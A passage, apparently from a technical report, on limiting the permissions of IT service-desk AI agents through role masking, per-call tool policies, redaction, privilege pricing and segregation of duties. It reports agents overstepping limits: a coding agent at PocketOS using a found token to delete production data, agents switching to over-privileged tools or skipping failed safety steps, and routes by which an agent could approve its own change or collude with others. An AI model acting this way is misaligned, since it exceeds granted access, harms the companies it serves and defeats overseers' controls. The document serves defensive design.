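An agent that runs as an AI user keeps all of that account's roles, and administrators cannot configure a mask for it. ServiceNow reasons that an administrator chooses an AI user's roles and can fit them to the job, whereas nobody knows in advance who will invoke a dynamic user's agent. This reasoning holds as long as the account serves one agent and somebody removes the roles it no longer needs. An AI user also lets people with few roles start an agent that has many, which ServiceNow presents as one of its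 purposes, so the list of who may invoke the agent matters much more.

One workflow can involve both an AI user and a dynamic user. ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* describes a workflow that runs as an AI user and calls a masked agent running as a dynamic user. The agent gets only the roles that are in both the AI user's account and the agent's own list, so the roles of the person who started the workflow no longer count. In the reverse case, a masked workflow calls an agent that runs as an AI user, and the agent gets every role of that account regardless of the workflow's mask. Only the masks below the last AI user in the chain limit what the tools can read, so anyone reviewing a workflow should find that user.

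At night, the gateway agent starts work when a new ticket arrives, with no user present. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, masking still applies to agents that start automatically, but the invoking context is a "system session" instead of an individual user. U in the formula then stands for that session's roles. An administrator has to check these roles because they can't be inferred from an employee's job. If the session has many roles, only the masks limit the agent, and the run fails if the session lacks the log role. For unattended work, an AI user with two or three roles is easier to predict than a system session.

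The trigger settings have also changed. An older edition of ServiceNow's *Add a trigger to an AI agent* describes a form where the administrator chose which user's name the run would be logged under, and a custom script could pick any user. The form in the September 2026 edition has no such field. In that edition, ServiceNow advises customers to switch on a trigger only once they are confident in how the agent runs, and suggests testing both its execution and who can access it.

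### Differences between releases

ServiceNow calls this control "role filtering" in its manual for the Zurich release and "role masking" in its manuals for the later Australia and Brazil releases. Chen dates the masking requirement to patches from December 2025, some time after ServiceNow introduced the choice between dynamic and AI users.

The requirement has exceptions. An administrator with elevated access can tick a box marked "allow all roles" for a particular agent, though ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* recommends against it. A system-wide setting turns masking on or off. It is on by default, but ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* lists its fallback value, which applies if the setting is missing, as off, so a customer should confirm that the setting exists.

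On instances first activated with the Australia release, nobody can invoke an agent without its own access control list. Earlier releases allowed access in that case. Customers who upgrade keep the old default until an administrator opts in to the new one, so two companies on the same release can have opposite defaults.

In November 2026, ServiceNow described another arrangement for the Brazil release, in which several business units share an agent and each adds its own roles to the approved list. This keeps the units from overwriting one another's entries, but the list then includes every role that any unit has added. If HR adds "HR reader" to a shared diagnostic agent, the agent also gets that role when an administrator who holds it runs a VPN diagnosis, unless the workflow's mask removes it.

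### When the layers conflict

An agent can fail to run even when each setting looks reasonable. ServiceNow requires the invoking user, or the relevant AI user, to satisfy the access control list of every component assigned to the agent, including those the run will not use. Suppose the gateway agent has a tool for ordering replacement laptops that only procurement staff may invoke. When the administrator starts the agent on the VPN ticket, the run fails, even though the ticket doesn't require that tool.

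A workflow's mask can cause the same result. The software checks an agent's list of allowed roles against the roles left after the workflow's mask. If the diagnostic agent's list includes only the system administrator role, the administrator in the example can't use the agent, because the workflow's mask has already removed that role.

This kind of failure is safe, and administrators can trace which list or mask stopped the run. Ticking "allow all roles" or switching to an AI user with broad roles clears the error, but it is dangerous because it gives the agent more access than it needs on every later ticket. Moving the laptop tool to a separate workflow takes longer but adds no access.

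The agent may also try to get around a restriction by using another tool. Many of the eleven models tested in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) switched to broader, more powerful tools after a narrow one failed. If the gateway agent has both a restricted log reader and a general database query tool, it could try the query tool when the log reader refuses a request, so the rules on which records it can read have to cover both.

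### What a diagnosis needs to see

Narrowing the agent's access can deprive it of evidence about a fault, because that evidence is mixed with material it should not see. The gateway's log contains usernames and the addresses of employees' home connections. Past tickets may include a password that somebody pasted in when asking for help, and the configuration management database would show an intruder much of the network's layout. *LLM4Log* (2026) reviews diagnostic systems that work from logs, sometimes combined with other sources such as tickets and knowledge bases.

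Letting an agent decide what data to read works poorly. In *PrivacyPeek* (2026), all ten agents tested took in data outside the scope of their task, at rates from 6.8% to 52%, and agents that completed more tasks tended to take in more. Instructions help somewhat. In *GapLeak* (2026), telling web agents to restrict their access raised their privacy score from 10.3% to 23.3%, but their task success fell from 52.8% to 29.8%. Software-enforced limits could protect privacy better, but they may also prevent the agent from finishing work it otherwise could.

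Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many IT tickets an agent fails to solve because role masking hides data from it. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) observes that only some test suites model role-based access. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that withheld data from models diagnosing faults in cloud software.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) reports such an experiment with open models on two systems. Removing metrics (numerical readings such as processor load) typically reduced accuracy at locating the fault by 7 to 15 percentage points. Removing logs reduced accuracy at naming the type of fault by up to 13 points. Removing traces, the records of how requests pass between services, often improved the results, apparently because the models relied too heavily on them. The models were poor at diagnosis to begin with. Even on the easier system,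 the best model's top three guesses included the right location and type in only 36% of cases.

Choosing a repair may depend on context even more than finding the fault does. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026), a simple statistical classifier led to a valid repair in 6.6% of 302 incidents when it had only logs, and in 46.0% when it also had events, metrics and the state of the running system. The language models' gains from the added data varied.

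### Filtering, redaction and temporary access

Filtering before retrieval gives the strongest protection, because the removed data never reaches the agent. It doesn't have to make the diagnosis worse. In *EviRCA* (2026), ordinary software reduced the raw monitoring data to short "evidence cards", which the model then read through read-only tools. It got 43.9% of 335 cases fully right, against 13.1% for an agent that used the same model but wrote code to search the raw data. The two systems also differed in ways other than data access, and the filter selected for relevance, not privacy, so the comparison mainly shows that an agent doesn't need all the raw data to do well. In a smaller test, *LogSieve* (2026) trimmed the logs of failed software builds by an average of 40%, and the model gave 16 of 20 failures the same classification as it had with the full logs.

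However, the model can't recover what the filter drops. On one of EviRCA's three systems, the faulty component was missing from the cards in 89.6% of the failed cases with a network cause, the kind of fault a VPN gateway has. The value of a source also varies greatly between systems. Removing traces lowered EviRCA's score by 45.1 percentage points on a telecom system and by 3.7 on a bank's. A company would have to measure this for itself, for instance by running the agent on closed tickets with and without each source.

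Redaction after retrieval leaves the agent more context, but the tool's account can still read everything, so anyone who steals its credential gets the unredacted records. Redaction also misses some sensitive data. The best systems in *RedactionBench* (2026) averaged 0.71 on the benchmark's own score. Some products don't redact by default. In Workato's *Agent Studio security*, detection of personal data is an option that builders can add, while the filter against prompt attacks is always on.

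How names are redacted affects diagnosis. If each server's name is replaced with a consistent placeholder, such as HOST-1, the agent can tell that two tickets concern the same machine, whereas a black bar in both hides the connection. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück et al., 2026) compared the two methods using GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. On a test of multi-step reasoning, the model scored 0.70 with placeholders and 0.52 with plain redaction. On a test of answering from retrieved documents, which is more like searching past tickets, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 even with placeholders. Telling the model about the anonymisation made no clear difference.

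Secrets such as passwords should be the easiest material to remove, because a diagnosis rarely depends on their exact text. But in *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a judge model chose the answer to the unredacted prompt over the answer to the redacted one in 80% of 50 cases involving secrets. Both the answering model and the judge were small, and the answer the judge chose wasn't necessarily more correct.

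Temporary read access gives the agent full detail, but only for the duration of a task. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) describes such a scheme. It suits the login server's log, which the gateway agent needs only for some tickets. But read permissions are the hardest to choose correctly. Three of them, for databases, email and the company wiki, made up 58% of the unneeded grants by Noyan's trained model at its recommended setting. Expiry also doesn't remove text the agent has already read, which stays in its working memory and in anything it wrote to the ticket.

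A sensible setup for the gateway agent combines a permanent filter that lets it read only the gateway's own log, a temporary grant to read the login server's log, and placeholders that replace usernames in both logs.

Hiding records can also make an agent's actions less safe. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, gave six models office tasks in which company records determined whether an action was allowed. When the records plainly ruled the action out, the agents still took it in 3.5% of runs. When the experimenters hid the deciding records, they took it in 10.3%. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 such actions. Without those tasks, the gap between the two conditions shrank from 6.8 percentage points to 1.8, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

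The same problem could arise with an agent that resets passwords but can't read the security team's files, because it can't tell when the team has frozen an account. A tool can check the account and return only "frozen" or "not frozen", so the company doesn't have to give the agent access to the files. The company can also set the reset tool to run only if the check returns "not frozen".

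## Limits on which tools it can call, and with what inputs

If a password-reset tool rejects requests for frozen accounts, the agent can't use it to reset them, regardless of what the agent has read or concluded. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues for deciding permission separately for each tool call.

### From the tool list to the gateway

Suppose the gateway agent concludes one night that the VPN service needs a restart. Its call then passes through five stages:

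1. The software around the model gives it a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it accepts.
2. The model picks a tool.
3. The model fills in the inputs, here the name of a service and the name of a machine.
4. A policy check outside the model compares the finished call with written rules and either passes it on or refuses it.
5. The gateway applies its own rules to the account behind the call.

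The model chooses only the tool and its inputs, and ordinary software controls the rest. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends checking every call against a declared policy before it runs.

A policy for the restart can be very short:

```
default: refuse

allow restart_service
  when caller  == "gateway-agent"
   and service == "vpn"
   and host in ["vpn-gw-1", "vpn-gw-2"]
```

| Call | Result | Reason |
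|---|---|---|
| Restart "vpn" on vpn-gw-1 | Allowed | Every condition holds |
| Restart "vpn" on payroll-db | Refused | The machine is not on the list |
| Restart "dns" on vpn-gw-1 | Refused | The rule names another service |
| Run the typed command "restart vpn" on vpn-gw-1 | Refused | No rule allows the command tool |

The policy refuses the last call, even though it would have the same effect as the first, because a tool that accepts any typed command can do almost anything else. Machine names must match exactly for a similar reason. A rule that accepted any name beginning with "vpn-gw-1" would also accept vpn-gw-10, which might serve another office.

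The gateway's own check matters because the policy applies only to calls that go through the policy check. If the agent finds an administrator's password in an old script and logs in to the gateway directly, it bypasses that check. A separate account that can only restart the VPN service limits the damage from mistakes in the policy, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do with somebody else's password.

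*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes a working version of these checks. The agent's token lists the permitted actions and resources, and the service compares each request with that list before carrying it out. One variant also ties the token to a cryptographic key. It behaved correctly in all eight prepared cases, including a stolen token, a replayed request and an action outside the token's limits. These results show that the code works as designed, but they don't show whether it would withstand a determined attacker.

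In another variant, a separate policy program decides whether to allow the call, and the service refuses the call if the program's response is missing or malformed. This is the safe default, but it can stop the agent from making a repair. If the policy program is reachable only through the faulty VPN gateway, the agent can't restart the gateway, so a person has to do it.

### Why a tool's name is too coarse

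The ServiceNow executive Mike Hurt warned against confusing password resets with reopening frozen accounts. A single directory tool, such as "update user", could do both. A reset requires proof that the person asking owns the account. Reopening a frozen account requires the security team's consent, and the account's owner may be the person under investigation.

If an "update user" tool can reset passwords and reactivate suspended accounts, a rule that allows it by name permits both. The company can split the tool in two, as long as the reset tool doesn't also reactivate the account, or keep one tool and let the agent change only the password field. Either way, whether to allow a reset also depends on whether the account is suspended. The policy check has to look that up in the directory rather than rely on the agent's input, because the agent may be wrong or misled.

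A fixed allowlist of tool names is still worth having. It takes little effort to set up, an auditor can read it in a minute, and it keeps irrelevant tools away from the agent. But it can't separate harmless from harmful uses of a permitted tool. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a more flexible version, in which a language model chose the permitted tool names anew for each task. This version completed fewer tasks and let through more attacks than rules that also covered inputs, because it had to either block a tool completely, which broke legitimate tasks, or allow it completely, which let attacks succeed.

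GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a beta feature that sorts tools into read, write and delete. By default, agents can use read tools freely, while write and delete tools need a person's approval. Administrators can change the setting for each tool, and a tool they deny disappears from the agent's list. A project can tighten its group's rules but not loosen them. If a persistent error prevents the software from loading the rules, the agent gets no tools.

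Categories make sensible defaults for a company with hundreds of tools, but actions in the same category can differ widely in danger. Commenting on a ticket, resetting a password, reactivating an account and restarting a gateway are all writes. GitLab's documentation is also inconsistent about tools that have no rule set. Its table of defaults requires approval for writes and deletions, but according to a later passage, tools without a rule are always allowed. A customer should set an explicit rule for each dangerous tool and test it.

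### Rules on inputs, and permissions for one task

Progent is a programmable policy system that uses rules like those in the VPN example. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a tool when the inputs meet certain conditions. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. Because nobody can write a policy for every possible request, a language model drafts one from the user's request before the agent has read any outside text. The model can propose changes as the work goes on.

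A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. Progent applies narrowings automatically, and any other change needs approval. On the VPN ticket, limiting the log reader to one machine would take effect at once, while adding the login server's log would need approval. A misled model can propose a dangerous permission but can't grant it.

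Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with malicious instructions planted in the material. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the software automatically approved every expansion of the policy to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first draft of the policy, left unchanged, cut successful attacks to 2.5%, and human review of the policies cut them to zero.

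Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so reviewers would have had little to do, though fault-finding would probably produce more of them.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that Progent does not address harmful text in the agent's answers. The paper also warns that a malicious tool result could lead to an update that loosens the policy. The solver catches such an update, but this helps only if the approver refuses it.

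Progent also supports fixed, company-wide rules that a policy for one task can't override. The VPN policy belongs among these rules. The model could then narrow an agent's permissions for each ticket, but it couldn't add payroll-db to the list of machines.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) narrows an agent's access at every step instead of once per task. It labels tools that only read as low-risk and tools that make lasting changes as high-risk. While the agent is reading, it has all the low-risk tools. When it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets only the tools in those calls. If it proposes both kinds together, the software postpones the high-risk calls.

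A second language model then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of progress on the task but not the agent's reasoning. This prevents the agent from using its reasoning to justify the call, but the protection still depends on a model's judgement. The summary also draws on tool results, which an outsider may have written.

On AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacked versions, attacks succeeded less often against AgenTRIM than against the benchmark's own defences, and AgenTRIM completed more tasks than the unprotected agent. It took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much. The delay hardly matters for a password reset, but it might matter during a major outage.

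Neither *Progent* nor *AgenTRIM* gives the share of legitimate calls that its checks wrongly blocked. Both measure task completion, which also depends on how well the agent works around a refusal. Shi and colleagues report that Progent preserved task success, but Betser and colleagues read its published results as a clear loss. Noyan counted wrongly withheld permissions directly and found too many for a service desk to ignore.

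*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes the strictest limits, in a system called PAuth. An agent typically holds permission for an operation, such as restarting services. PAuth would instead derive permission for a single task from the user's request, and it is designed to work without trusting the agent. The usual objection is that ordinary language is too vague to yield a precise permission.

The objection is strong for the VPN ticket, which describes only a symptom, but an approved change request specifies the service, the machine and the action. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* likewise took the permissions for each task from a list that people had reviewed and the model could not extend. A company that writes templates for standard changes already has most of such a list.

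### Agents that pick the stronger tool

Policy checks limit which tools an agent can call, but the agent still chooses among the permitted ones. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* measures that choice with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six simulated tools that can each do the job, three with modest privileges and three with excessive ones. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal HR process, write directly to the employee database, or update every company directory with master credentials.

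The weaker tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The benchmark counted a failure if the agent used a stronger tool within five turns while a weaker one remained untried.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Infrastructure tasks, the closest to IT operations, had some of the highest rates, including 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 14.3% for GPT-5.2. Errors caused much of this behavior. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two.

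Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce excessive tool choice. It cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of excessive tool choice rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at excessive tool choice worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. Most companies rent their models and can't retrain them, so they need a remedy outside the model.

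### Privilege as a price

Elastic least privilege, a proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, would give the agent a reason to prefer the weaker tool. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each loan expires, and while it lasts it draws on a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

cost = s × Σ(h × w)

where w is the power of each borrowed permission (for instance 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering), h rises when the agent keeps asking for more, and s rises as the agent approaches a combination of permissions that the company forbids.

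The system shows the agent how much of its budget each tool would use and how much its unused permissions are using. The agent can return a permission early. When the system refuses a request, it gives the reason and any alternative that would use less of the budget. If the budget runs out, the system withdraws all borrowed permissions, whether or not the agent has taken these figures into account.

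In an illustrative simulation, a coding agent has to repair a failing build. Read access to the code costs 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together cost 12. An agent that borrows both for the full 20 minutes spends 240 units. One that keeps read access throughout but borrows write access for only six minutes, after reading for six, spends 93. The prices are arbitrary, and the simulated agent was written to respond to them. It was an open question whether real models would do so.

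In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested part of this approach in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models. In one condition, every tool's description ended with a label such as "administer, cost 9/10". In another, the agent had a written instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after an error. A third combined the two. Nothing enforced the labels, and there was no budget.

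The first call to each weaker tool always failed and a second call always worked, so the agent never needed a stronger tool. The first figure in each table cell is the percentage of scenarios in which the model used a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones. The second is the percentage of scenarios it completed without using a stronger tool.

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
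|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 / 18.8 | 19.1 / 21.5 | 9.9 / 39.5 | 2.9 / 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 / 3.9 | 5.7 / 5.7 | 5.0 / 18.8 | 0.9 / 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 / 5.5 | 5.5 / 14.2 | 3.9 / 19.9 | 1.7 / 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 50.9 | 2.4 / 52.4 | 1.5 / 68.9 | 0.0 / 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 / 11.9 | 1.1 / 14.7 | 0.7 / 30.0 | 0.9 / 20.0 |

Labels reduced early use of stronger tools by nearly every model, but several models mostly just used them later. With labels alone, Qwen3.5 might try each weaker tool once, get three errors and then use the stronger tool. ToolPrivBench's original measure doesn't count this, because the agent has already tried every weaker tool. The instruction did more than the labels to help agents finish tasks safely, perhaps because it told them to retry.

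Claude's completion rate was low for a different reason. It usually tried each weaker tool once, reported the errors and stopped, which is safe but leaves the ticket open.

The labels' content mattered more than their precision. When the experimenters replaced the labels with response times in the same format, early use of stronger tools didn't fall significantly on any model, and on DeepSeek it rose to 30.7%. But on two small models, most of the benefit remained when 30% of the costs were random.

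Labels and a sentence of instruction take almost no effort to add, so a company may as well use both, but they can't replace enforcement. With both in place, Qwen3.5 still used a stronger tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios. The models tested were not the newest available in October 2026, and newer ones may do better. Where a weaker tool is enough, removing the stronger one from the agent's list is more reliable.

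### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, a company that sells software to car-rental businesses. PocketOS kept the data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Although this was not an ITSM agent, the same thing could happen in any IT department that leaves credentials where an agent can access them.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the first account. By his telling, he was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a credential that would allow the deletion and found a Railway token in an unrelated file.

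PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed destructive operations across the account. The agent deleted the production data volume and the backups stored on it with a single call, in nine seconds. The agent later wrote, when asked to explain, that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken its instructions. Crane blamed Cursor's safeguards and Railway's design, in particular the breadth of the token and the lack of a confirmation step.

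Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, did not dispute the deletion. According to Railway, a customer's agent with a fully privileged token had called an older interface that lacked the delayed deletion used elsewhere on the platform. Early reports described the loss as permanent, but Railway later recovered the data from its own backups and added the delay to the older interface.

The accounts differ over who was most at fault, but all say that the token was valid for the deletion. An allowlist of the agent's official tools would not have prevented this, because the agent made its own call with a credential it had found. The last possible check was on Railway's servers, which accepted the token. They would have rejected a token limited to web domains, whatever the agent had decided. PocketOS could also have kept production credentials out of files that an agent working on the test copy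 could read.

### After a refusal or a failed call

The PocketOS agent made its mistake while trying to get past an obstacle. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a safety step fails and the agent finishes the job without it. On the VPN ticket, that step might be to back up the gateway's configuration before installing a patch. If the backup service is down, the agent may install the patch anyway to close the ticket.

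In one study, seven models were given tasks that required a backup before editing a file, a scan before uploading one, or an access check before querying a database. When the relevant safety service was made to fail, the agent dropped the protection afterwards in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when faults were placed at random. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so a service desk that counted only closed tickets would have recorded successes. Even when nothing failed, the models skipped a required protection in 33.5% of runs.

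Clearer error messages did not always stop agents from taking unprotected actions. In 68 of 1,296 runs in a follow-up, agents went ahead after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, attaches the requirement to the action rather than to a particular tool. For example, an exact copy of the current configuration must exist before the patch, but the agent may make it with any suitable tool. ARGUS can test a proposed detour on a simulated copy of the system, and it checks the requirement again immediately before the real action.

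In 864 further runs, all 97 losses of protection occurred without ARGUS. A gate that covers every route should prevent such losses by design, so the task completion figures are more informative. When the safety service failed and ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks. When ARGUS also returned what was missing and how to obtain it, the model finished 21 of 33. The same change raised DeepSeek Flash from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, while Qwen Plus improved less.

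The gateway agent's next step therefore depends on why the call failed. After a temporary error, it can retry the same tool a few times, but it should first check whether the restart went through, because a lost reply looks the same as a failed restart. If a safety step has failed, the agent must use an equivalent one or stop. If the policy blocks the call, the agent should record this in the ticket and ask the person responsible, rather than look for another tool with the same effect.

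The wording of a refusal can prompt an agent to look for a way around it. Progent's default message includes the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try other tools or inputs and continue the task. That instruction is reasonable when the policy covers every route to the blocked action, but it would have been bad advice at PocketOS, where a powerful token was stored in a file. A better message for the gateway agent would be that payroll-db is outside its permissions and that the database team handles restarts there.

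Permission can also be lost while the agent is looking for a workaround. Ma and colleagues scripted 112 cases in which an approval expired, changed or became impossible to confirm before the final action. A version of ARGUS that relied on the original approval stopped none of these actions. A version that checked the approval again at execution stopped all 112 and still let the agent finish when the approval remained valid.

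## Permissions that are harmless alone and dangerous together

A policy check that examines one tool call at a time can allow every step of a harmful sequence. Suppose the gateway agent may read the login server's log, which contains usernames, and may comment on tickets, some of which outside suppliers can read. An administrator would probably approve either permission alone, because the agent needs the log to diagnose the problem and comments to reply to the employee. Together they let the agent copy the log into a ticket that a supplier can read, although nobody gave the supplier access to the log.

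Microsoft warns of the same pattern in an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, where each connection looks low-risk on its own. According to Kurtz and Krawiecka, existing access-management systems were not built to detect when a series of authorised calls goes beyond the task that justified them.

An agent may also be able to grant others access that it lacks, which Parisel (2026) calls gatekeeping in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*. For example, an agent that can approve requests to join a log's reader group can give someone else access to the log without being able to read it. A review of what the agent can read would miss this.

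Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents may reach a forbidden result by pooling their capabilities, even if neither could reach it alone. The proof needs only two capabilities and a result that requires both. For example, leaking a log might require both reading it and posting to a ticket. If a combination is safe, however, each of its parts is safe too, as *Runaway Reaction* (2026) shows for packaged agent skills. A company therefore learns more from checking an agent's whole set of permissions than from checking each one separately.

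### An agent that approves its own change

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers a set of such tools. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) lists the 83 tools of an open-source MCP server that Echelon AI Labs wrote for ServiceNow's platform. Eight of the tools handle changes, including ones that create, submit and approve a change request. The server's page in Glama's public registry, *ServiceNow MCP Server*, shows that it logs in with one configured account and offers every tool unless an administrator chooses a smaller package.

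Suppose an agent with all these tools decides to patch the VPN gateway:

1. It calls `create_change_request` and describes the patch as a normal change.
2. It calls `submit_change_for_approval`. In the code in Glama's *submit_change_for_approval*, this tool moves the request to Assess and creates an approval record, on which it names no approver.
3. It calls `approve_change`. In the code in Glama's *approve_change*, this tool finds the approval record, marks it "approved" and moves the request to Implement, skipping Authorize and Scheduled. The tool accepts an approver's ID but never uses it, and it does not check who filed the request.
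4. The agent installs the patch, if it also has access to the gateway.

The change is now recorded as approved, although no second person or agent has examined it. ServiceNow's platform may still block the third step if the account lacks permission to approve or if the company has set a rule against self-approval. The tool itself has no such rule, so preventing self-approval depends on the platform's settings.

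Removing `approve_change` from the list leaves the agent other ways to approve a change or bypass approval. The sample requests on the registry page include updating a change and setting its state to Implement, giving a user a role so that he can approve changes, and creating a user who will act as an approver. The server also has tools that add members to groups and delete steps from workflows. If the account's permissions allow it, an agent could make itself an approver or remove the approval step.

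### Splitting the work between accounts

Choosing a smaller package of tools does not separate duties. The server's "change coordinator" package still includes approvals, and every package uses the same account. Adobe makes the general point in its own MCP server's manual: "Toolsets do not change permissions."

Segregation of duties requires separate accounts, with limits that the platform enforces:

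| Account | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing agent | Create and submit change requests | Approve them or move them to Implement |
| Approver | Approve or reject requests | Create or edit them |
| Repair agent | Carry out an approved change | Create, edit or approve requests |

None of the three may edit groups, roles or workflows. If the proposing agent now calls `approve_change`, the platform rejects the call because the agent's account lacks the permission. The agent can't give itself that permission, and the log shows which account attempted the approval.

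The separation has to cover direct access to the platform as well as the tool list. Bechard and colleagues found that agents using this MCP server completed only 11.5% to 18.5% of ServiceNow tasks, depending on the model, while agents that wrote their own commands in a terminal completed 73.6% to 79.1%. A company therefore has good reason to prefer the terminal, but an agent using it can send the platform any request its account allows.

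JFrog's release management software creates a change request when a new version reaches a chosen stage, but a ServiceNow user must approve it, according to JFrog's *Complete a Change Request*. *L3M* (2026) applies the same separation of duties to agents that extend themselves. An agent can grant permissions to agents it creates but never to itself. In one pattern, the agent that builds a program can't run it, and the agent that runs it can't alter it.

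An approval must also cover exactly what will run. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system with a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. The first version checked only the description of an action, so an agent could obtain approval and then swap the file. A later version tied each approval to the file's exact contents but let the agent reuse the approval. Jing fixed this by making each approval valid only once. If the patch or the request changes after approval, the gateway should send it back to the approver.

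In Jing's benchmark, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3% with direct execution to 7.7% with the full system. A sandbox, which limits what a program can access, accounted for the drop from 30.8% to 7.7%, so dividing roles provided only part of the protection. Jing did not test agents that collude.

### When two agents count as one

A proposer and an approver that run on the same model are likely to miss the same problems, even if they have separate accounts, and a malicious ticket that works on one may work on the other. Bechard and colleagues tested a planner and an executor that shared both a model and a set of tools. That arrangement may help with long tasks, but it doesn't segregate duties, because either agent can do everything the other can.

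Using a different model as the approver helps only somewhat. Jing told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had them judge 150 cases five times each. One treated "please execute this" as authorisation, while the other two asked for confirmation even of legitimate deletions. Their mistakes differed, but together the three permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. A fixed rule or a person should therefore make the final decision on a risky change.

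If one engineer can edit both agents' roles and instructions, she controls both sides of the approval, and so does anyone who steals her login. The two agents therefore need owners in different teams, and neither owner should be able to change the other's agent.

A message channel between the proposer and the approver lets the proposer argue with the approver or pass on text from an attacker. Jing cites an industry analysis in which Kovrr warns that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". Researchers have shown that one ServiceNow agent can recruit another. CISA (2026) also links interconnected agents to privilege escalation and gaps in accountability.

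### The least-autonomy model

Parisel's model is meant to find such links before anyone exploits them. It counts both an agent's own permissions and what the agent might achieve through other agents it can influence.

The model places the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, departments at depth 1, and so on. The distance between actions a and b on two different resources is

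d(a, b) = max(F(a), F(b)) × 2^−(2D+1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a sensitivity score from 1 to 2. Two actions on the same resource have distance zero. Parisel calls d a "blast radius", but it measures how far apart two resources are in the company, not how much damage an action would do.

Two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other can read, or if they can exchange messages. The influence potential Φ(U → V) is then the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. For agents that exchange messages, it is the largest distance between any action of one and any action of the other. The model draws an arrow from U to V when they meet and

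Φ(U → V) ≥ θ

where θ is a threshold that the company chooses. A message channel always counts in both directions, because an agent that only receives tasks can still influence the sender through its replies.

An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No two actions within any agent's effective autonomy are further apart than a set budget.
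- The company has explicitly permitted every arrow.
- No pair of agents meets the test for collusion.

The collusion test flags an agent that can approve access for another agent it influences, or that can influence whoever approves its own access. It also flags arrows that connect areas the company has decided to keep apart. "Collusion" here doesn't require intent, since a badly designed workflow or a compromised agent can produce the same result.

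The main result is that these warnings are monotone. Lowering θ can add arrows but never remove them, so an existing warning remains. It also remains when the company examines a larger group that includes the same two agents, so adding a supervising agent can't clear the warning while the original link exists. Raising θ may clear it, but doesn't change the agents' permissions.

The model is a worst-case analysis that treats the powers of every agent within reach as available. It leaves out time, conditional approvals and the order of actions. Its labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not availability, so it does not count outages, the most obvious harm from a badly timed restart. The results also depend on the company describing its resources and approval rules correctly.

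### Three agents and one gateway

Suppose the company divides the VPN repair among three agents. The diagnosis agent reads the gateway's log and writes the change request. The approval agent reads the request and writes an approval. The repair agent reads the approval and restarts the gateway. The records belong to the service desk, and the gateway belongs to the network department. Both units are directly below the top of the tree.

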